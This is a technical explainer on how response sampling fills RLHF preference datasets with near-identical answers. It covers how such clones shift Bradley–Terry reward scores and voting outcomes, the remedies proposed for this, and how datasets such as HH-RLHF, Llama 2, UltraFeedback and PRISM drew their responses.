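# How response sampling fills preference datasets with near-identical answers

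## What a clone set is and how it enters a preference dataset

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two or more answers and a record of which answer a person or an AI judge preferred. Developers train chat models on these datasets using several methods, the best known being reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Language models usually write the answers, and a model that answers the same question several times tends to repeat itself, occasionally word for word but more often with small changes. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, calls options clones if they sit next to one another in every voter's ranking.

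Adding clones, or near-copies of an answer, to preference data can change the scores that the standard method learns from it, as Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025). Clones also use up labels, since an annotator who picks between two near-copies reveals very little. The paper leaves open how often clones occur in real datasets.

### One prompt, from sampling to training

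Suppose a developer wants a chat model to give good answers to the question "How do I stop onions from making me cry?" *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps for doing this. First, the developer trains the language model to follow instructions. Second, the developer collects preferences and uses them to fit a reward model, which scores any response. Clones enter at this step. Third, the developer trains the language model to write responses that score well.

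The developer sends the onion question to a model, say, four times. Each answer is a response (many papers write "completion"), and the four together form the candidate pool, which is everything the model produced for that prompt before anyone paired, ranked or discarded it. Four responses make six possible pairs. The developer may show annotators one or more of these pairs. Alternatively, the developer may have annotators rank all four responses and then convert the ranking into pairs, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes as common. When an annotator reads two responses and picks the better one, the result is a preference pair, made up of the prompt *x*, the preferred response *y*⁺ and the rejected response *y*⁻.

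Some annotators also rate how strongly they prefer the winner. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to discard that rating and record only which response won. Meta used the ratings as a margin in the training formula for Llama 2, but dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. A pair of near-copies therefore usually looks the same in the data as a pair with one excellent response and one useless one.

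To get from labels to scores, most reward models rely on an assumption that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that an annotator prefers response *y* to response *y′* depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With equal rewards the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 makes it 73%, and a gap of 2 makes it 88%. Training looks for the rewards under which the recorded labels are most probable, which amounts to making this sum, taken over all preference pairs, as small as possible:

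$$\sum \log\big(1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}\big)$$

A pair that the reward model orders correctly with a gap of 2 adds 0.13 to the sum. A pair with no gap adds 0.69, and a pair it orders wrongly by the same gap of 2 adds 2.13, so wrongly ordered pairs influence the model most.

In the last step, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty keeps the language model from moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. It keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption, but measures a response's reward by how much more probable training has made it than it was under the starting model.

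### Temperature, top-p and the choice of model

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities, and a random draw picks the token. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give the formula with the temperature *t* included:

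$$p(\text{token } l) = \frac{\exp(u_l/t)}{\sum_{k} \exp(u_k/t)}$$

Here *u*ₗ is the logit of token *l*. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, they are 87%, 12% and under 2%, which raises the chance that two independent draws pick the same token from 51% to 77%. As the temperature approaches zero, every draw picks the most likely token, so all responses to the prompt are the same. At temperatures in between, one early difference can change the rest of a response, so a low temperature makes near-copies more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

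Developers have a reason to lower the temperature anyway. Holtzman and colleagues found that sampling from the unaltered probabilities of GPT-2, a model from 2019, gave incoherent text. They blamed the tail of the distribution, the tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up often enough to derail a sentence. A lower temperature makes these tokens less likely, which improves quality but reduces diversity.

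Their remedy was nucleus sampling, now usually called top-p. At each position it keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, rescales those probabilities to sum to 1, and draws from the set. In the three-token example at a temperature of 1, a *p* of 0.9 keeps the first two tokens (67% plus 24%) and gives them 73% and 27%. The set varies in size by position, typically from one token to a thousand. Where it holds a single token, every response that has reached that point continues with that token. An older method, top-k, keeps a fixed number of tokens at every position.

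*A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* (2020) treats all three methods as transformations of the same next-token distribution. Developers can combine them. When the temperature is below 1, all three move probability towards tokens that were already likely.

The developer also decides which model to sample. On-policy sampling draws responses from the model being trained, while off-policy responses come from elsewhere, such as an older version of the model, another company's model or a human writer. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses separate symbols for the model that generated the pairs and the reference model in the training step, because the two can differ. Off-policy responses may come from many models, but they may also all come from one, as on-policy responses do, so off-policy sampling doesn't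 guarantee variety.

### Clones in an election and clones in a pool

The idea of clones comes from voting. *Independence of clones as a criterion for voting rules* (Tideman, 1987) starts with a school election. At twelve, Tideman ran for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle and nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. If all of Charlotte's voters ranked Michelle second and all of Michelle's voters ranked Charlotte second, then the two girls were clones, and Michelle would have won if Charlotte had not been on the ballot.

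By his definition, a group of two or more candidates, but not all of them, is a set of clones if no voter ranks an outside candidate between two members of the group or level with any of them. Voters may still firmly prefer some clones to others. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) contrasts this with a later definition by Laslier, which requires every voter to be indifferent between the clones.

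Tideman's definition concerns only the ballots, so two candidates with nothing in common could satisfy it by accident. But he had closeness in mind, and wrote that when a group satisfies the definition, the rankings fit the hypothesis that its members are "arbitrarily close to one another in some shared perceptual space".

Annotators of preference data seldom rank a whole field. They compare two responses at a time, often with some inconsistency, and the test on full rankings has nothing to work on. Procaccia and colleagues therefore start from the space itself. They represent each response as a vector of numbers and count two responses as approximate clones when the vectors lie very close together and all annotators value the two responses almost equally. Their example is a response in which a synonym has replaced one adjective. To connect closeness with value they assume that, for every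 annotator *i* and some constant *K*,

$$|r_i(y_1) - r_i(y_2)| \le K \, \lVert y_1 - y_2 \rVert$$

A small step in the space can change an annotator's reward only a little. If the step changes the reward by at most 0.1, then under the Bradley–Terry formula the annotator chooses the response with the higher reward at most 52.5% of the time, which is close to chance. The test for approximate clones is stricter than Tideman's in one respect, because two responses that differ only in a bad typo could be clones in his sense even if every annotator strongly preferred the clean one, but they would not be approximate clones.

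A clone set is a group of clones or approximate clones in one candidate pool. Halpern and colleagues explain that such sets form because a model's probability often concentrates on a few meanings and styles, so the same substantive answer appears in many versions that differ in wording, length or the order of the explanation. They argue that the number of versions reflects the sampling and filtering as much as anyone's preferences.

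### Where the repetition sits

If three of the four onion responses recommend chilling the onion and the fourth recommends a sharp knife, three of the six possible pairs contain two chilling responses. The other three pair a chilling response with the knife response.

If the developer has annotators label a chilling–chilling pair, the repetition is inside the labelled pair, and the label records the winner of a near-tie. If the developer labels only a chilling–knife pair and discards the other two responses, the repetition was in the candidate pool but doesn't appear in the labelled pair. Anyone who later downloads a dataset with one pair per prompt will find two distinct pieces of advice and can't tell that three-quarters of the pool were clones. In a common arrangement that Procaccia and colleagues describe, the model writes two new responses when an annotator is ready to compare them,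 so the pool is the pair and each response takes part in a single comparison.

Repetition also occurs across prompts. A model may open its answers to thousands of different questions with the same sentence, or the same question may appear twice in the dataset. Responses to different prompts are never compared with each other, and a clone set contains only responses from one pool, so it does not include these repeats. They are a matter for ordinary data cleaning.

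### Degrees of sameness and how to measure them

The table compares four possible second responses with the first response, "Chill the onion for 30 minutes before you cut it." The first three rows show three degrees of sameness, and the last is meant to mislead the measures. The counts treat each word as one token and ignore capitalization.

| Second response | Relation to the first response | Word edits needed | Two-word sequences in common (of 9) |
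|---|---|---|---|
| Chill the onion for 30 minutes before you cut it. | Identical text | 0 | 9 |
| Chill the onion for 30 minutes before you slice it. | Near-identical wording | 1 | 7 |
| Half an hour in the fridge first makes an onion sting less. | Same content in different words | 12 | 0 |
| Don't chill the onion for 30 minutes before you cut it. | Opposite advice | 1 | 9 |

Exact copies are easy to handle because a plain string comparison finds them, and Halpern and colleagues note that developers can often merge them before training. Procaccia and colleagues think exact copies are unlikely in model-written text anyway, which is plausible for a response of several paragraphs but much less so for a one-line answer.

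Token edit distance is the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Researchers usually divide it by the length of the texts, since ten edits mean more in a sentence than in an essay. It works well for near-identical wording but fails on paraphrase. The fridge response needs 12 edits and is 12 words long, so it looks as distant as an unrelated sentence. The measure also penalises rearrangement. If two responses contain the same two paragraphs in opposite order, one paragraph has to be deleted and reinserted token by token.

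A measure of n-gram overlap counts the sequences of *n* words that two texts share, and moving a paragraph leaves most of these sequences intact. Self-BLEU, one of the statistics that Holtzman and colleagues use, applies this to a group of texts by scoring each one on its overlap with the others. A high value means the group is repetitive. N-gram overlap also fails to detect paraphrases, and stock phrases inflate it. Two responses that both begin "To stop onions from making you cry" share seven words even if their advice differs.

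Cosine similarity goes after meaning. An embedding model, trained so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, converts each response into a vector, and the measure is the cosine of the angle between two of them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Two vectors that point the same way have a cosine similarity of 1. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2cos(*u*,*v*), so a cosine of 0.9 corresponds to a distance of about 0.45. Ranking pairs from most to least similar therefore gives the same order with either measure. Procaccia and colleagues used distance in a small experiment on descriptions of Paris, with vectors from an OpenAI embedding model.

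Of the three measures, cosine similarity has the best chance of recognising that the fridge response is related to the first one. Its weakness is the opposite of edit distance's, because it can overstate similarity. All responses to the onion question are about onions, knives and tears, so their vectors will be fairly close together whatever they recommend. The "Don't" response is hard for every measure. It needs a single edit and keeps all nine word sequences, and an embedding model may well place it close by. An annotator who knows the right answer would still value the two responses very differently, so the assumption that close responses have similar value fails in such cases.

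A cosine value also depends on the embedding model, so a 0.9 from one model may not mean the same as a 0.9 from another. Researchers also disagree about what value marks a duplicate. Halpern and colleagues raise a similar problem with the correction for clones that Procaccia and colleagues propose. The correction depends on one chosen embedding and one chosen distance, so the difficulty shifts from detecting duplicates to "specifying when responses count as close".

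## What theory predicts about the number of clones and their effect

A developer who has chosen a measure of sameness and a cut-off can sort a model's responses into kinds. The expected number of clones then depends on how often the model produces each kind, and their effect on the learned scores depends on how annotators compare the kinds.

### How many clones to expect

Suppose a model answers the onion question by recommending chilling 60% of the time, a fan 30% of the time and a sharp knife 10% of the time. Two independent draws both recommend chilling with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, both recommend a fan with probability 0.09, and both recommend a knife with probability 0.01. So they match 46% of the time. For kinds with probabilities *p*ᵢ,

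$$P(\text{two draws match}) = \sum_i p_i^2, \qquad P(n \text{ draws all match}) = \sum_i p_i^n$$

All four sampled responses match 14% of the time. Even when they don't, at least two must match, because there are only three kinds of response. On average, 2.8 of the six possible pairs match, so a developer who sends random pairs to annotators would use 46% of the labels on pairs whose responses give the same advice.

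A lower temperature makes this worse. If temperature acted on whole answers, a temperature of 0.5 would square each probability and rescale the results to sum to 1.

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chilling, fan and knife answers | 60%, 30%, 10% | 78%, 20%, 2% |
| Two responses match | 46% | 65% |
| Four responses all match | 14% | 38% |
| Average number of kinds among four responses | 2.1 | 1.7 |
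| Four responses include no knife answer | 66% | 92% |

Temperature acts on individual tokens rather than whole answers, so the right-hand column is only an approximation. Suppose half of a model's answers recommend chilling, always in the same words, and the other half recommend a knife, in five equally likely wordings. If the first token determines the advice and a later token determines the wording, a temperature of 0.5 leaves the split at 50–50. If the first token differs in all six versions, the same temperature raises the share of answers recommending chilling to 83%.

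The figures also depend on how finely the answers are divided into kinds. Separating fridge answers from freezer answers lowers the match probability. Two answers with the same advice may also differ so much in quality that annotators would not value them almost equally, so 46% is an upper limit on the share of approximate clones here. Two answers drawn from *k* kinds match at least 1/*k* of the time, so to get the rate down to 5%, a model needs at least 20 kinds of answer and has to use them evenly. Fine-tuning usually raises the match rate, since it rewards the kinds that annotators already like.

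### What one extra copy does to the scores

Suppose 20 annotators each rank three responses: A (use a sharp knife), B (chill the onion) and F (run a fan). Three rank them ABF, five AFB, nine BAF and three FBA.

The Borda count gives a response one point for every response that an annotator ranks below it. Adding up these points is the same as counting wins in head-to-head comparisons:

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against F | Points | Points after cloning B |
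|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 8 | 17 | 25 | 33 |
| B | 12 | – | 12 | 24 | 34 |
| F | 3 | 8 | – | 11 | 19 |

A leads B by 25 wins to 24. Then the model produces a second chilling answer, B′, which half the annotators rank just above B and half just below. A wins 8 more comparisons, all against B′. B wins 10 more, because half the annotators prefer it to B′. Although no annotator has changed their ranking of the original knife, chilling and fan answers, B now leads A by 34 to 33, and B′ also has 34.

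When a response is copied, each other response gains as many points as it already wins against the original, and the original gains half a point per annotator. Cloning therefore helps a response against those it beats head to head and hurts it against those that beat it. A copy can also decide which of two other responses scores higher. A copy of F would give A 17 more points and B only 12, widening A's lead to 42 points against 36.

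The number of copies of B decided the winner, and that number came from the sampling, though one could argue that the copy improved the outcome, since 12 of the 20 annotators prefer chilling to a knife and 12 prefer it to a fan. Voting theorists want to rule this out with a requirement called independence of clones, under which adding or removing a clone should not change whether a candidate outside the clone set wins, or which one. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) warned that the Borda count "badly violates" this requirement. They added that near-identical chatbot responses may be quite common, but their position paper gave no figures.

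### Why a reward model inherits this

Reward models don't count Borda points, but the Bradley–Terry fit ends up ordering responses the same way. In the usual analysis the fit includes a penalty on the squared rewards, which keeps them finite when one response wins every comparison. This is the regularised fit. At its minimum, a small change to any one reward neither raises nor lowers the total, and working out that condition for response *x* gives an equation that Procaccia and colleagues prove in full:

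$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{y} p(x \succ y) \;=\; \lambda\, r(x) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{y} \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big)$$

The left side is the average win rate of *x* in the data, taken over all *m* responses, with its comparison against itself counted as a half. On the right, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the sum is the average win rate that the fitted rewards predict. With the fitted rewards held fixed, the right side is the same increasing function of *r*(*x*) for every response, so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the unpenalised equation to Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments.

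For the 20 annotators, a fit without the penalty puts A ahead of B by 0.07 before the cloning and B ahead of A by 0.05 afterwards. The next training step can enlarge these small gaps. In the idealised solution that Halpern and colleagues give, training multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(β*r*) and then rescales the probabilities. A larger β lets the language model move further from its starting point. At a β of 20, the gap of 0.07 multiplies the odds of A over B by about 4, and the gap of 0.05 after the cloning multiplies the odds of B over A by almost 3.

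The fitted rewards also don't match the annotators' preferences. Before the cloning, they imply that A beats B in 52% of comparisons, but the real figure is 40%. One number per response can't reproduce all three head-to-head results, so the fit only approximates them, and the make-up of the pool determines how much weight each comparison gets.

Halpern and colleagues define a response's Borda score as its chance of beating an opponent drawn at random from the distribution that supplied the candidates, so repeated sampling affects the score directly. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, the model produces B (chilling) 60% of the time, F (a fan) 30% and A (the knife) 10%. A then scores 54.5% and B scores 54.0%, so the reward model ranks the knife higher. With the sharpened probabilities for a temperature of 0.5, A scores 49.0% and B scores 52.2%, so it ranks chilling higher, even though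 the annotators are the same. In this example, A outscores B only if fan answers make up more than two-sevenths of the pool.

Clones can change the ranking of responses only if the pool holds at least three kinds of answer and annotators disagree in a way that a single scale of rewards can't fit. If all annotators share one set of rewards and choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, then with enough data the ranking is the same whatever the pool. If the pool holds only two kinds of answer, the kind that wins head to head has the higher average win rate in any mixture, so clones can't reverse the ranking.

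### Robustness to approximate clones

Independence of clones concerns only who wins, whereas a reward model produces a score for every response, so Procaccia and colleagues needed a different requirement. Take any pool and any tolerance δ, however small. There must be some distance ε such that, whenever a new response *x*′ lies within ε of an existing response *x*, the rewards *r* before the addition and *r*′ after it satisfy

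$$|r'(x) - r'(x')| \le \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad |r'(z) - r(z)| \le \delta \ \text{ for every existing response } z$$

A method is robust to approximate clones if it gives two near-identical answers almost the same reward, and adding one of them barely changes the rewards of the existing answers.

The requirement applies only when the data are representative, meaning that the recorded win rates equal the true ones in the population. This restriction is sensible because, when comparisons are few, a near-copy adds labels about roughly the same answer, and a good method should learn from them.

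Procaccia and colleagues prove that the regularised Bradley–Terry fit is not robust. Their counterexample has three responses and three types of annotator: 40% rank the responses *a*, *b*, *c*; 30% rank them *c*, *a*, *b*; and 30% rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. Each annotator has rewards of ln 100, ln 10 and 0 for their first, second and third choice, and chooses with Bradley–Terry noise. Overall, *a* beats *b* 64% of the time, *b* beats *c* 64% of the time, and *c* beats *a* 55% of the time.

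Each response's win rates, counting a half against itself, sum to 1.59 for *a*, 1.50 for *b* and 1.41 for *c*. Adding an exact copy of *c* raises *a*'s total by 0.45 to 2.04 and *b*'s by 0.64 to 2.14. The cloning therefore moves *b* into first place, while *c* itself stays last. Making ε smaller doesn't prevent this, because the copy is at distance zero from the original.

Someone who can add responses to a pool could also exploit this to raise *b* over *a* by submitting versions of *c*, even if every annotator labels them honestly. In the abstract of their conference version, Procaccia and colleagues give both adversarial manipulation and inadvertent repetition as reasons why a dataset may be unbalanced.

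### Weighting responses by how unusual they are

The proposed remedy is to keep the clones but give them less weight. It treats every possible response as a point in a space. Each observed response gets a weight equal to the share of the space in its Voronoi region, which is the part closer to it than to any other observed response. Responses in a crowded part of the space divide that part between them, so each gets a small weight, while an isolated response gets a large one.

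Procaccia and colleagues illustrate this with a square with sides of length 1 and three responses at the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1). The weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. They then add a response at (0.9,1), close to the third corner. The new response gets 0.395 and the weight of the response at the corner drops to 0.025, because nearly every point on that side of the square is now closer to the new response. Together the two have 0.42, slightly more than the 0.375 the corner had alone. The other two weights fall slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24.

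The weighted fit multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses, and does the same for the penalty:

$$-\sum_{x,y} w(x)\,w(y)\,p(x \succ y)\,\log \sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_x w(x)\,r(x)^2$$

The resulting rewards follow a weighted average win rate, in which a win over a response counts in proportion to that response's weight. If the three kinds of onion advice occupy equal regions and the two chilling answers split theirs, A scores 58.3% and B scores 56.7%, the same as before the cloning. If the responses are already evenly spread, the weighted and standard fits give the same rewards.

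The main theorem of Procaccia and colleagues is that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones, provided that annotators' rewards change only gradually across the space. The proof goes from the original pool to one with an added clone in three steps. The first step switches to the new pool's weights, the second splits the original response into two identical ones, and the third gives one of them the clone's win rates. Splitting the response changes no reward. The other two steps change each reward by at most a constant times √ε, where ε is the distance between the clone and the original, so making the distance four times smaller halves the bound. The constant is larger when the penalty is weaker or when some response in the pool has a very small weight.

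The theorem limits how far rewards can move, but the winner can still change if two responses had nearly equal rewards beforehand. It also doesn't guarantee that the rewards are accurate. Procaccia and colleagues prove separately that no method can reliably recover a mixed population's average rewards from pairwise labels. Even with only two types of annotator and two responses, they construct two populations that prefer the same response a third of the time but have very different average rewards.

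The weights are based on volume in an embedding space, which has no necessary connection with quality. A garbled response that resembles nothing else in the pool would get a large weight. The developer also has to set the boundary of the space, and a wide boundary includes regions that correspond to no sensible answer. Developers could avoid the weights by deleting near-copies before training, but they would need a cut-off for how similar two responses must be to count as copies.

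### The "Describe Paris" study

Procaccia and colleagues tested both fits on a single prompt, "Describe Paris". OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated the annotators. For each comparison in the first dataset, the researchers drew two topics at random from food, art and romance, with repeats allowed, and had the model write a short description of Paris focused on each. They then drew an annotator type and told the model to choose between the two descriptions as that annotator would.

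| Annotator type | Really likes | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of annotators | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% of annotators | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% of annotators | Art | Food | Romance |

The second dataset differed only in its list of topics, which also included "restaurants". The added topic acted as a clone of food and raised the share of food-related descriptions from a third to a half. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons.

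The researchers turned each description into an embedding and trained small neural networks to predict rewards from the embeddings, averaging the results over 20 runs. They estimated each description's weight by scattering 100,000 random points through the embedding space and counting how many fell nearest to it.

With the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward in the first dataset and art had the highest in the second. With the weighted fit, the average rewards for food, art and romance stayed roughly the same in both datasets. Procaccia and colleagues then repeated the weighted fit in a smaller space, limited to points whose coordinates were within a factor of two of an observed description's, and romance came first in both datasets.

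The study shows that the problem can still occur with text, embeddings and a neural network in place of exact win rates. The researchers designed it so that clones would matter, giving the annotator types the same cyclical structure as in the counterexample, with romance, art and food in the roles of *a*, *b* and *c*. The clones came from the researchers' list of topics, so the result doesn't show whether gpt-4o-mini would produce them unprompted. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" to mix topics more evenly.

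Procaccia and colleagues' other main caveat is that the theory assumes annotators compare every pair of responses many times, whereas each response in the Paris study took part in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar responses and treating each group as a single alternative, which would give every group many comparisons. The groups could still be approximate clones of one another, as with "food" and "restaurants". The theory also assumes that annotators compare every response with every other, which doesn't happen in a dataset with many prompts. Procaccia and colleagues expect similar results in that setting but have not proved them.

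### Picking one favourite from several

Annotators sometimes pick only their favourite from a longer list of responses. Clones do a different kind of damage here, because they take votes from each other. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a group choosing between a Chinese restaurant, which 52% prefer, and an Indian one. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. If its supporters split evenly between the floors, each floor gets 26% and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%.

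*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows how the same thing happens in reward learning. IIA stands for independence of irrelevant alternatives, which here means that the relative chance of choosing one option over another doesn't depend on what else is on the list. The multi-option version of the Bradley–Terry model assumes this. If people are equally likely to prefer dogs or cats, the model gives "dog" a 50% chance against "cat". Adding "feline", another word for "cat", with the same reward lowers the chance of "dog" to a third.

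Suppose 60% of people want one kind of answer and 40% want another, and the list contains two responses of the popular kind and one of the other. If the 60% split evenly, each popular response gets 30% of the choices and the unpopular one gets 40%. A model fitted to these choices gives the unpopular response a higher reward than either popular one, by ln(4/3), or about 0.29.

Xu and colleagues prove a general version for a simplified population, in which each person wants one of two kinds of response and is indifferent between responses of the same kind. The language model supplies *k* responses at a time, and a share ζ of its output is of the first kind. If *k* is at least 3 and the share of people who want the first kind is below

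$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^k}{1 - \zeta^k - (1-\zeta)^k}$$

then with enough data the trained model almost never produces the first kind. They prove the same for DPO.

Lists that contain only one kind of answer don't show which kind is better. *F* is how often the first kind would win in the remaining lists if people chose at random. If people choose it less often than that, the fit gives it the lower reward. With lists of two, *F* is 50%, so a simple majority is enough. In one of their simulations, 60% of people want the first kind, and 80% of the starting model's output is of that kind. With lists of four, *F* is 66%, so 60% is too little and training removes the answer that most people want. As the lists get longer, *F* approaches ζ, and the share of supporters that a kind of answer needs approaches its share of the pool. The kind that the model produces most often therefore needs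 the most supporters.

Xu and colleagues also ran an experiment with the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions to prefer an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time. The simulated annotators picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. Xu and colleagues trained one reward model on 800 lists with one answer from each source, and another on 800 lists with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. They tested both on fresh pairs.

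The reward model trained on pairs predicted the choice about 70% of the time. The one trained on lists of four did so less than 50% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and tended to score GPT-3.5 higher. This fits the vote-splitting account. The three GPT-4 answers in each list together get 70% of the choices, less than the 75% they would get if the choices were random. Each gets about 23%, while the single GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%. Xu and colleagues used simulated annotators and report results for one prompt, though they say other prompts gave similar results.

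They consider the flaw less pronounced in the usual set-up with pairs. That is right for their simplified population because it has only two kinds of response, but the counterexample with *a*, *b* and *c* shows that using pairs doesn't prevent the flaw once there are three. Lists are common in some products, for instance when a model suggests several replies to a customer-service worker, who picks one. These lists differ from the rankings that developers convert into pairs. A ranking records every head-to-head result, so near-copies don't take votes from each other, although they still change the average win rates.

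Xu and colleagues also found that two training methods, inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration, fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning aims to produce each kind of answer as often as people prefer it, and uses the language model's own log-probabilities as rewards. If 60% of people prefer the first of two kinds, the method makes each response of that kind 1.5 times as probable as each response of the other. With ten possible wordings of each, the first kind makes up 60% of the output, as intended. With ten wordings of the first and 100 of the second, it makes up 13%. Long answers usually allow more wordings than short ones, so Xu and colleagues expect the method to favour long answers. Sequence likelihood calibration fails in a similar way. Both failures depend on how many equivalent wordings the language allows, so removing copies from the candidate pool would not prevent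 them.

### Would a different voting rule help?

Some voting rules are independent of clones, and researchers have proposed using one of them for training. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average when people compare a draw from each. For the 20 annotators, the maximal lottery puts all its weight on chilling, which wins both of its head-to-head contests. After the cloning, the two copies of chilling together still get all the weight, however it is split between them.

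*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) compares maximal lotteries with standard RLHF on synthetic preferences. With two options, the RLHF-trained model almost always chose the majority's favourite, but when a third was added, it switched almost entirely to the other original option. The maximal-lottery method chose the majority's favourite in both cases. The third option was not a clone, so the test concerns sensitivity to the pool of options in general. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies do not affect maximal lotteries, but that approximate clones can change the result however close they are.

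Other voting rules have the same weakness. In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) studied instant runoff, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule, all of which handle perfect clones correctly. He measured how close two candidates are to being clones by the share of voters one would have to remove so that all the rest ranked the two side by side, and by the average number of swaps between neighbouring candidates each ballot would need to achieve the same result. These measures can differ sharply. In an example with ten voters and 100 candidates, nine voters rank two candidates side by side and the tenth puts them at opposite ends. Removing the tenth voter, 10% of the total, makes the two candidates clones, but doing so with swaps takes 98 of them, an average of 9.8 per ballot.

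With four or more candidates, none of the three rules is independent of approximate clones in general, however close the clones are to perfect. With three candidates, Delemazure proves that a weaker guarantee holds if the pair is close enough. These results don't contradict the theorem about the weighted fit, which only requires that scores change little. A voting rule must pick a winner, and a very small change can alter who wins a close contest.

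The evidence from real votes is more encouraging than the worst cases. Delemazure examined local elections in Scotland, votes in mini-jury deliberations and judges' rankings in figure skating, and found that approximate clones were common in some of these settings. The closer two candidates were to being perfect clones, the less often removing one changed the outcome, especially under the three clone-independent rules. The candidates were people or other fixed options, so these results don't measure how often language models produce clones. The measures also need each voter's full ranking, so they don't work on a dataset that records only one comparison per prompt.

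## How the main datasets drew their responses, according to their own papers

The number of near-identical answers in a candidate pool depends on which models wrote the responses, how many each model wrote, and with what settings. Some developers of the best-known datasets had one model answer each prompt twice, while others had four different models answer once each.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes how OpenAI collected preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) introduced HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *Llama 2* (2023) describes the data Meta gathered for its chat model. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 instead of human annotators. For *The PRISM Alignment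 Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to rate answers in live conversations.

| Dataset | Source of the responses | Responses per prompt | Form of the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarisation data | Current and initial versions of the model in training, various baselines, and the original reference summary | Several | People pick the better of two |
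| HH-RLHF | Versions of one 52-billion-parameter model, with few exceptions | Two | Crowdworkers pick one and indicate how strongly they prefer it |
| Llama 2 | Two variants of the model, at varied temperatures | Two | Annotators pick one |
| UltraFeedback | Four models out of a pool of 17 | Four | GPT-4 scores all four |
| PRISM, first turn | Four models out of a pool of 21 | Up to four | Participants rate each response on a slider |
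| PRISM, later turns | The model that the participant rated highest | Two | Participants rate each response on a slider |

The papers give less detail about temperature. Kirk and colleagues list the settings for each model. Cui and colleagues give no temperature where they describe their sampling, and the values of 1 and 0.7 later in their paper are for tests of trained models. Bai and colleagues also give none in their section on data collection, but they do say there that they stopped using top-p when comparing versions of their model, because people preferred the RLHF-trained models' answers without it. Those comparisons also went into the training data.

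None of the three papers mentions duplicate responses. Cui and colleagues looked for repeated text only between their prompts and the test sets of three benchmarks. They searched for shared 13-token sequences and removed 48 matches.

### HH-RLHF: one family of models

Anthropic's crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two responses at each turn and picked the more helpful one. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful one. Each conversation continued from the chosen response and typically produced about four comparisons. Bai and colleagues collected the data in three stages.

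| Stage | Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | One model, trained to behave as if it had been shown examples of good conversations | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same model, with a preference model selecting from several samples, usually 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | A succession of RLHF-trained models, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | None |

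The rate of near-identical answers is easiest to estimate for the base stage, because both responses are sampled from the same model. In the onion example, the model recommends chilling 60% of the time, a fan 30% and a knife 10%, so two responses make the same recommendation 46% of the time.

Rejection sampling can raise this figure, even when the candidate answers vary, because the same preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) selects both responses. Suppose the system draws 16 answers for each response and shows the one the preference model scores highest. If the model always scores chilling highest, practically every selected response recommends chilling. If it always scores the knife highest, 81% of selected responses recommend the knife, because a batch of 16 usually contains at least one such answer. Two selected responses then match 70% of the time.

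Bai and colleagues worried that their online stage would produce data of limited diversity, because RLHF tends to lower a model's entropy, concentrating its output on fewer answers. As a partial remedy, they deployed several versions of the model at once, taken from different points in training and different weeks, and wrote that this would "(perhaps)" improve diversity. All the versions were still trained from the same starting model.

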